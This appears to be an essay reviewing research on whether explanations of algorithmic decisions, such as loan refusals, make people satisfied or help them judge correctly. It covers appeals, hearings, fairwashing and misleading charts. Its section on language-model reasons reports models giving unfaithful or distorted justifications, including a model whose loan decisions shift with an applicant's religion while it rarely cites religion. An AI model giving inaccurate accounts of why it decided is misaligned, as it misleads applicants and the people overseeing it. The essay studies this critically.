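If a glance from an official is enough to make an algorithm seem fair, an organisation can win approval with little effort. The 2026 study calls this "human-washing". Maria might feel better after learning that an employee had confirmed her refusal, but if he spent ten seconds on it, he probably wouldn't have noticed a mistake.

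### A hearing before the decision

An appeal comes after a decision, while a hearing lets people speak before it. Chen and colleagues' 2022 experiments tested hearings using a character named John, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. The first experiment had 1,710 participants and covered all three cases, and the second had 5,086 and covered only bail. In hearings before an algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words as input for the algorithm.

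The researchers also varied whether the reasoning was easy to follow. In the easy version, the decision-maker used a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor mattered. In the other version, the process was too complex to describe in simple terms.

A hearing raised perceived fairness by about 0.3 points in both experiments, and so did reasoning that people could follow. Neither gain differed significantly between human and algorithmic decision-makers. In the bail experiment, the two gains added up to

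0.287 + 0.295 ≈ 0.58,

which matches the gap between human and algorithm. An algorithm that offered both did about as well as a human judge who offered neither.

These participants evidently valued a chance to be heard about as much as being able to follow the reasoning. It is less clear how much they would have missed a hearing if nobody had mentioned one. Participants in the no-hearing group read that some people get a hearing but that John did not, so they may have objected to his unequal treatment.

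The preference for human judges seems to have little to do with being heard. In a further analysis, beliefs about John's chance to voice his arguments accounted for only 2% of the gap between human and algorithm, compared with 29% for beliefs about accuracy and 27% for thoroughness. The accuracy result fits poorly with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's finding that accuracy did not explain the dislike of algorithms. Neither team could randomly assign these beliefs, so the evidence for what causes the gap is weaker than the evidence that it exists.

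### Asking for an exception

Maria paid late because she was in hospital, and she wants the bank to overlook it. The bank's record is accurate and its rule is clear, so neither a better explanation nor a correction would help her.

Woodruff and colleagues introduced the term "negotiability" for being able to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the formal criteria. Someone who asks for this is not claiming that the data are wrong or that the decision breaks the rules. One American participant gave the example of a family facing huge medical bills after a child falls out of a tree. Other participants valued the inconsistency of human staff, because a credit card company might refuse a request at eleven o'clock and grant it at one. They expected an algorithm to give the same answer every time, and perhaps at every bank.

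Some participants who commented on Kim's loan also wanted the decision to be negotiable. One thought a human would have overlooked such a narrow miss, and 47 of the 267 wanted applicants to be able to discuss the decision with a person. People may value such influence even if they seldom use it, as Lee's groups did when they could adjust their snacks.

Exceptions tend to favour people who are confident, well connected or similar to the person deciding. One workshop participant spoke fondly of bank managers in the Old West, who would lend to a man because they knew his family. A newcomer with the same income would not have got the loan. A bank can reduce this risk by listing the circumstances it will consider, such as illness or bereavement, but the list then becomes another set of formal criteria, and someone with an unlisted misfortune is in the same position Maria was in at the start.

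### What an appeal needs

If people mainly want to change decisions, perhaps a bank could offer an appeal without an explanation. One workshop participant would have been content with this, choosing the most accurate credit-scoring system as long as there was someone to appeal to. Another disagreed: "You need the explanation to make the appeal." Yurrita and colleagues also argue that people need solid arguments to contest a decision and can't form them without an explanation. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) base a right to explanation in the courts on the value of explanations for contesting decisions.

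The ratings of Kim's loan seem to support the bank. The chance to appeal raised perceived procedural fairness about as much without an explanation as with one, and a Bayes factor favoured no interaction by about 13 to 1. But participants didn't have to write Kim's appeal, so they had little reason to think about what it would contain. They had also all seen the ten items the bank asked for. John, too, always knew what his hearing was about. In the camera case, he knew the decision depended on whether the lens was smudged and the photographs discoloured. Neither experiment tested an appeal or a hearing for someone who knew nothing about the grounds for the decision.

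Suppose instead that Maria's credit record wrongly includes a loan that belongs to another woman with the same name. The bank thinks Maria pays $890 a month on her debts, but she really pays $640. It would have approved her if her payments were $700 or less.

If the bank sends only a refusal, Maria can reply that she is reliable and has a steady job, but she has no reason to mention a loan she has never heard of. A human reviewer using the same record will probably refuse her again. Yet participants in the loan study thought this kind of review was about as fair as one that accepted new information.

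A list of factors with her figures would reveal the mistake, because she would see $890 and know it was wrong, but a ranking of factors without figures would not. A counterfactual might reveal it, depending on which one the bank picked. If the bank wrote that payments of $700 or less would have been enough, she would notice that hers were already lower. If it wrote only that she could have had a smaller loan, she might take it and never find the error. Even a specific reason, such as "your debts are too high", could sound plausible to someone who does have debts.

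To contest this refusal, Maria needs at least:

- the fact that counted against her and the figure the bank used;
- the source of that figure, including the entry for the other woman's loan, so that she knows what to disprove;
- instructions for sending evidence to someone who can correct the record and change the decision.

She doesn't need the weight of every factor or an account of how the model works.

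Her chance of getting the mistake corrected is roughly

chance that she finds it × chance that the reviewer acts on her evidence.

An explanation and an appeal are poor substitutes for each other because each is of little use without the other. In an invented example, a clear letter and a good review might give a person a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of a successful appeal. With the same review but no explanation, the chance might be 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.05. With a clear letter but a reviewer who can't look at new evidence, the person has no chance.

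Other objections need more information. In a preliminary study, Yurrita and colleagues asked 58 people what they would want to contest about a refused loan. The factors and their weights came up in 28 answers, and the use of AI in 10. To argue that the bank shouldn't count her postcode, Maria would need to know that the bank counted it and how it justified doing so. To show that the bank discriminates, she would need other applicants' results. She would need less information to ask for an exception, but she would still have to know which fact she wants the bank to excuse.

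An appeal without an explanation would be most useful if the bank looked for the error itself. Maria would ask for a review, and an employee would check every entry in her record. But the employee would probably have to ask her whether the other woman's loan was hers, and in asking would tell her what she needed to know.

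## Whether explanations should make people satisfied or make them right

Suppose a bank refuses Maria a loan because her record still includes another woman's debt by mistake. A letter that gives only the reason, that her debts are too high, may satisfy her. If the letter also includes the bank's figure for her debts, she will see that it is wrong and complain. A bank that chose the letter that made the refusal seem fairer would leave out the figure, and Maria would think a mistaken refusal was fair.

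Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, argue that researchers who want explanations to raise perceived fairness assume the system is fair. In their view, an effective explanation raises perceived fairness if and only if the system is fair.

| | Perceived fairness rises | Perceived fairness falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair system** | Success: Maria learns that the bank looked only at her finances, and stops suspecting it. | Failure: Maria misreads a harmless note about her postcode and thinks the bank discriminates. |
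| **Unfair system** | Failure: a page of charts reassures Maria about a model that marks women down. | Success: Maria learns that the model marks women down, and objects. |

Taken literally, the rule is too strict, because someone who already fully trusts a fair bank can't rate it any higher. Schoeffer and Kuehl also give a version that avoids this problem, in which perceived fairness should be high when the system is fair and low when it is not.

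### Why one system is not enough

An experiment with a single system covers only one row of the table. In an invented example, researchers test two letters, and people who read neither rate the bank's fairness at 4.0 out of 7.

| | Rating, fair system | Rating, unfair system |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Letter A | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Letter B | 4.6 | 3.1 |

If the researchers had only the fair system, they would prefer letter A, which raises the rating by 1.0 points where letter B raises it by 0.6. But letter A works just as well for the unfair system. What matters is how differently a letter affects the two:

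(change for the fair system) − (change for the unfair system).

This is 1.0 − 1.0 = 0 for letter A and 0.6 − (−0.9) = 1.5 for letter B, so only letter B helps people tell the systems apart.

Schoeffer and Kuehl therefore planned an experiment with two lending systems, trained on 480 past home loan decisions. The fair system would approve men and women at the same rate, and the unfair one would decide mostly or entirely by gender. Each participant would see one system's refusals, either with one of the four styles of explanation that Binns and colleagues had used or, in a control group, with no explanation. Their 2022 experiment with Machowski, also on refused home loans, had only one system, so nobody can tell whether its participants were right to trust the system more. Dodge and colleagues did compare a more biased system with a less biased one, but had no control group without explanations.

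Even with two systems, such a test can judge explanations unfairly. Approval rates are measured across thousands of applicants, so an accurate explanation of one refusal may not show whether those rates are equal. Schoeffer and Kuehl accept that people may need different information to notice different kinds of unfairness.

### When people disagree about what is fair

One objection is that somebody has to decide which systems go in the top row, and even formal definitions of fairness can contradict each other. A lender that approves men and women at the same rate satisfies demographic parity, but if one group repays more reliably, its members may complain that the lender holds them to a higher standard.

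*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* reports two experiments in which 1,193 participants read about an algorithm that helped to choose job candidates or to decide on bail. People of all political leanings approved of an algorithm that treated every group alike and condemned one that favoured historically privileged groups. They disagreed about an algorithm that favoured historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals thought it as good as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as bad as favouring privileged groups. In bail decisions, the disagreement was between racial minorities and the majority. Telling people about past injustice in hiring or bail made no difference, apparently because they disagreed about which groups, if any, were marginalised.

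One reply is to test explanations on cases that almost everyone judges the same way. A lender that turns women down for being women is unfair by nearly any standard, and an explanation that makes people comfortable with it has failed. Schoeffer and Kuehl propose a second reply. Researchers can ask participants whether they would be troubled to learn that a system broke the fairness rule in question, and then count only those who hold that rule.

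This second reply suggests a version of the proposal that doesn't require people to agree. An explanation could succeed if it leads Maria to the verdict she would reach by her own standards if she knew all the relevant facts. A conservative and a liberal who read the same honest account of an affirmative algorithm would then disagree about it, but could both be judging appropriately. Lindermayr and colleagues hypothesise that people judge fairness mainly against their own understanding of how a system works and which features it uses. If they are right, researchers can first test that understanding with questions that have right answers, such as whether the system used gender, and then ask whether the system was fair.

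### Acceptance without good reason

The failure in the lower left of the table, where an unfair system gains approval, is easy to produce, and people may not even have to read an explanation. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2025), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that people who merely believed they could look up how an algorithm worked felt that they understood it better, and relied on it more without good reason. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. The effect also depended on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm. If the bank's letter ended with a link to a full account of its model, Maria might feel better informed without clicking on it, even if the linked page were blank.

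Explanations with no content can also persuade people. In a 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer (not the Langer of the job-interview experiments) and her colleagues had someone ask to go first at a copying machine. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed to a bare request, 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the person said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copying machine. With twenty pages, the empty reason did no better than the bare request (24% each), while the rush still helped (42%). So people accepted an empty reason when little was at stake and looked harder at it when the favour was large. This suggests that people might also look harder at empty explanations for decisions about loans and asylum claims. But in the German experiment with refusals by public authorities, a bare mention of regulations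 raised fairness ratings even for serious requests, although the people giving those ratings had nothing to lose themselves.

Malin Eiband and colleagues tested the same idea on software in 2019. They asked 30 people to use a program that recommended food and found that empty explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. With ten people in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

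A misleading explanation is worse than an empty one because it gives people false evidence. In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that an organisation can produce misleading explanations automatically, and called this fairwashing. Their method searches for a simple set of rules that gives nearly the same decisions as an unfair model but looks fairer. The organisation keeps using the unfair model and publishes the rules as its explanation.

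Simple arithmetic shows how much such rules can hide. Suppose a bank's model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. A set of rules that approved 500 of each would have to differ from the model on at least

100 + 100 = 200

of the 2,000 applications. It could therefore agree with the model 90% of the time and show no gap between men and women at all. Whether rules like that exist depends on the data, but a bank that advertised its explanation as "90% faithful" would be telling the truth. The missing 10% is where the discrimination is.

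This can also happen without anyone intending it. In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2021) criticise after-the-fact explanations of models too complex to follow, particularly counterfactuals. They think these explanations, which simplify what the model does, can mislead the public about which features matter morally. Maria, for example, learns from her letter that smaller debts would have got her the loan. This is true, but she may conclude that the model bases its decisions mainly on debts.

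The "trust junk" experiment by Correll and colleagues, in which extra charts made people trust a racist model more, shows how much an organisation can mislead people without making a false statement. The researchers reported that the model was 93.7% accurate but left out that predicting a pass for everyone who took the bar exam would have been 94.8% accurate. They showed every attribute in the data, which suggested that the model used them all, although it used only race and gender. For similar candidates, they showed real exam results instead of the model's predictions, so nobody could see that it predicted every Black man would fail. Of the 28 people who saw the least information, 12 raised problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Nobody in any group worked out exactly how the model made its predictions.

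### Whether explanations make judgements better

If satisfaction is a poor guide, we can instead ask whether explanations help people get things right. Most of the evidence concerns people who make decisions with a system's help, such as recruiters, rather than people like Maria. But the task is similar, since both have to notice when the system is wrong.

On average, explanations do very little to help people make better decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments in which people sorted cases into categories, for example by predicting who would repay a loan. Adding an explanation to AI advice improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16, with 7,706 participants). This means the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of the people without one,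 where 50% would mean no benefit. The gain was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the most carefully conducted studies, and 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. No type of explanation did significantly better than the others.

*Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether explanations expose mistakes. In the study, 218 people rated how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. They saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score from an AI system. Three scores were accurate, and three were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as grades and English skills, had raised or lowered the score.

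Anyone who compared the charts with the CV would have seen the mistake. One chart showed that the applicant's final grade had counted heavily against them, although the CV gave an above-average grade, and that their English skills had counted against them, although they were fluent.

Few people seem to have done so. Those with charts felt they understood the system better (3.04 against 2.58 on a five-point scale), but they were no more surprised by the inaccurate scores than those without. Their own ratings also stayed closer to the inaccurate scores, while the charts made no difference for accurate ones. The researchers had expected the opposite and found this result in an exploratory analysis, so it needs replication. People could still judge the scores without charts. On average, participants' ratings were 27 points away from the inaccurate scores and 15 points away from the accurate ones,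 on a scale from 0 to 100. They could check the scores against the CV, but the charts apparently led some of them to think they didn't need to.

Noticing unfairness and acting fairly can also come apart. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 people to predict whether borrowers would repay small loans on time, with advice from a model they had deliberately biased against women. It predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of

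40 / 60 ≈ 0.67,

where American anti-discrimination law treats anything under 0.8 as evidence of a problem. For some participants the model used gender openly. For others it used the borrower's university, and some of the universities were women's colleges. A feature that stands in for another like this is a proxy, as Maria's postcode might be for her ethnicity.

A chart of each feature's influence helped people recognise the bias when it showed gender but not when it showed the university. In both cases, people with charts accepted fewer women than people without them. Some of them therefore followed the system even though they rated it as unfair. Their predictions also became more accurate, because the researchers had built the data so that women repaid late more often. The charts helped people predict repayment but did not help them treat women fairly.

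More specific information helped. After ten cases, the researchers told participants that the model had failed the 0.8 test, and told some of them which universities were women's colleges. When the bias operated through the university, people who got this information along with charts became more likely to call the model unfair and treated women more fairly. Without charts, the same facts changed people's opinion of the model but not their decisions. They knew the model was biased, but perhaps couldn't tell when to overrule it.

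Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) are more pessimistic. They found that explaining which features mattered did not reliably make outcomes fairer. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule the AI when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted relevant features, but they were no more accurate when they did. When the features looked relevant, people tended to accept mistakes that matched gender stereotypes. They were reacting to whether the explanation seemed acceptable, which is a poor guide to whether the decision is right.

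### A parole experiment with a bias chart

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) makes the most encouraging claim. The researchers asked 48 Americans, split equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, to grant or deny parole to invented candidates. They based the candidates on real criminal records but made race and sex unrelated to reoffending. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how strongly the AI was biased and against whom.

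They measured fairness by the size of the gap between each person's accuracy for Black and for white candidates, and did the same for men and women.

| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy gap by race (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Accuracy gap by sex (points) | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Usability score (0 to 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |
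| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |

The gaps shrank by more than half, but people found the system harder to use. Taken at face value, this is a good example of an explanation making people fairer but less satisfied.

But the last row of the table is a serious problem. Someone who decides only eight cases will have a large accuracy gap by luck alone, just as eight coin tosses often come out lopsided. For a completely unbiased person who is right 60% of the time, the average gap is roughly

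0.8 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of candidates of each race. With 4, 8 and 16 candidates of each race, this gives about 28, 20 and 14 points. The gaps that Daish and colleagues found are no larger than these, so the whole improvement could come from the number of decisions. They report that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, which is hard to square with this calculation. Giving everyone the same number of cases in each condition would settle the matter.

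Two other measures are even less clear. People's denials of parole were correct more often with the chart (63% against 45% alone), but such percentages are unstable when a person makes only a few denials. The fall in usability doesn't have this problem, but people may have been tired of the system after 32 cases.

Even if the improvement is real, the information in the charts can't explain it. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the charts didn't indicate whether a recommendation was right. Seeing the charts may have reminded people to think about race. Daish and colleagues doubt this because participants completed the conditions in different orders, but a reminder could still work mainly while it is on the screen.

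### Reasons written by language models

A bank can now use a language model to write Maria's letter, or to assess her application and generate the reasons for the assessment. The letter will be fluent either way, which makes it more important to know whether the reasons in it are true.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) tested the first arrangement by having language models turn the figures behind an unfavourable decision into text. The figures included how much each feature had counted for or against the person. The models mostly copied the facts about the person correctly, but small models were right about whether a feature had helped or hurt only 71–76% of the time. In 86% of these mistakes, the model presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for turning them down.

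Many of these mistakes involved facts that sound bad but had counted in the person's favour, such as having no checking account in a set of German credit records. GPT-4o mini, a small model, never described these facts correctly, while two larger models did so 80–94% of the time. Some narratives reflected the language model's general associations, and others distorted the facts to fit the refusal. If Maria read that having no checking account had counted against her, she might open one and weaken her next application.

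When a language model makes the decision itself, there are no figures to compare its reasons with, so researchers change the application and see whether the decision changes. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, most from 2025, on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They created pairs of applications that differed in one respect and looked for differences that affected decisions but that the model rarely cited in its written reasoning.

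Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem when rejecting the first, but said good credit outweighed it when approving the second. Over 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses where the decision flipped. In hiring, several models favoured women or applicants with Black-sounding names by about three to five percentage points, also largely without citing gender or race.

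Each of those two loan explanations would look reasonable on its own. An applicant told that his debts were too high would have no reason to object, and he could discover the problem only by seeing the other explanation. The case is also hard for Schoeffer and Kuehl's proposal, because he could not have reached the right verdict by reading his own explanation carefully.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more favourable, finding that a language model's explanation of its own answer generally helps to predict how the model will behave. About 7% of explanations from leading models and 15% of those from small ones misled every predictor. The two findings are compatible. If religion changes only a few decisions in a hundred, someone who ignores it will still predict nearly all of them correctly, but for those few applicants the stated reason omits the factor that changed the decision.

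Maria would also want to know whether fixing the stated problem would change the result. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested this with small open models and trivia questions. A model chose among several options and named a fact it said was missing from the description of one it had rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact. In one part of the experiment, with three models, this changed the choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but in another part, with three different models, it did not. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the description already included the supposedly missing fact. Larger models may well do better, and choosing a film in a quiz is very different from choosing a borrower.

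The quality of an explanation may also depend on who receives it. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a fixed decision to justify and found that the quality of the justifications varied with the person's demographic group. Two customers refused for the same reason could therefore get explanations of different quality.

All five studies compare reasons with decisions or with each other. Researchers don't yet know how reasons written by language models affect people's judgements of fairness. The experiments with empty explanations and trust junk suggest that a well-written letter would raise perceived fairness whether or not it was accurate, but this still needs testing with people who have received such letters.

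### The case for satisfaction

Perceived fairness may still be worth pursuing for its own sake. A tax office or an asylum agency depends on people going along with decisions they dislike, and it can't do its work if they think it is corrupt, even if it is fair. Boulu-Reshef and Louafi (2026), in *Explaining Algorithms*, found that explanations reliably increased public acceptance of algorithms, although worries about privacy remained. Acceptance rose mainly because attitudes towards the systems improved, and less because people's beliefs changed. Someone who cares about consent may welcome this, but we would expect the same result if the explanations had done more to win people over than to inform them.

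Lindermayr and colleagues defend the subjective side on different grounds. They hold that fairness is fundamentally a human judgement, so formal criteria alone can't show that a system is fair. If nearly everyone subject to a system finds it unfair after learning how it works, the designers should wonder whether they chose the wrong criterion. On this view, people's judgements have authority only when they are informed, so approval from someone who has misunderstood the system is no evidence that it is fair.

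People may also want reasons because giving them shows respect. Maria could reasonably be offended if the bank refused her without explanation, even if the refusal was right and she could do nothing with the explanation. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* argues that an opaque system can also undermine people's autonomy by hiding how they could affect its results, even when the system is reliable and fair. Both arguments support explaining even decisions that no appeal would change, but they don't support letters written only to please. An empty reason is hardly respectful to someone who notices that it is empty, and a false one doesn't help her affect the result.

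A more practical defence is that auditors should perhaps make sure the system is fair while letters reassure the people it affects. Auditors can examine thousands of cases, so they are much better placed than Maria to discover that a model marks women down. Schoeffer and Kuehl agree that checking systems should not usually be the job of the people affected. But they reply that audits can be poor or selective, and that people then benefit from being able to judge for themselves. An auditor is also unlikely to notice that one loan on Maria's record belongs to another woman, because only Maria knows that.

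The two goals conflict less often than this may suggest. If the bank is fair, an accurate letter that also satisfies Maria spares her a needless grievance. The goals conflict when the bank could gain her approval only by leaving something out. The bank could ask whether she would still think the refusal fair if she knew the omitted information. If so, it has little reason to omit it. Otherwise, a high rating from her would only reflect what she hasn't been told.
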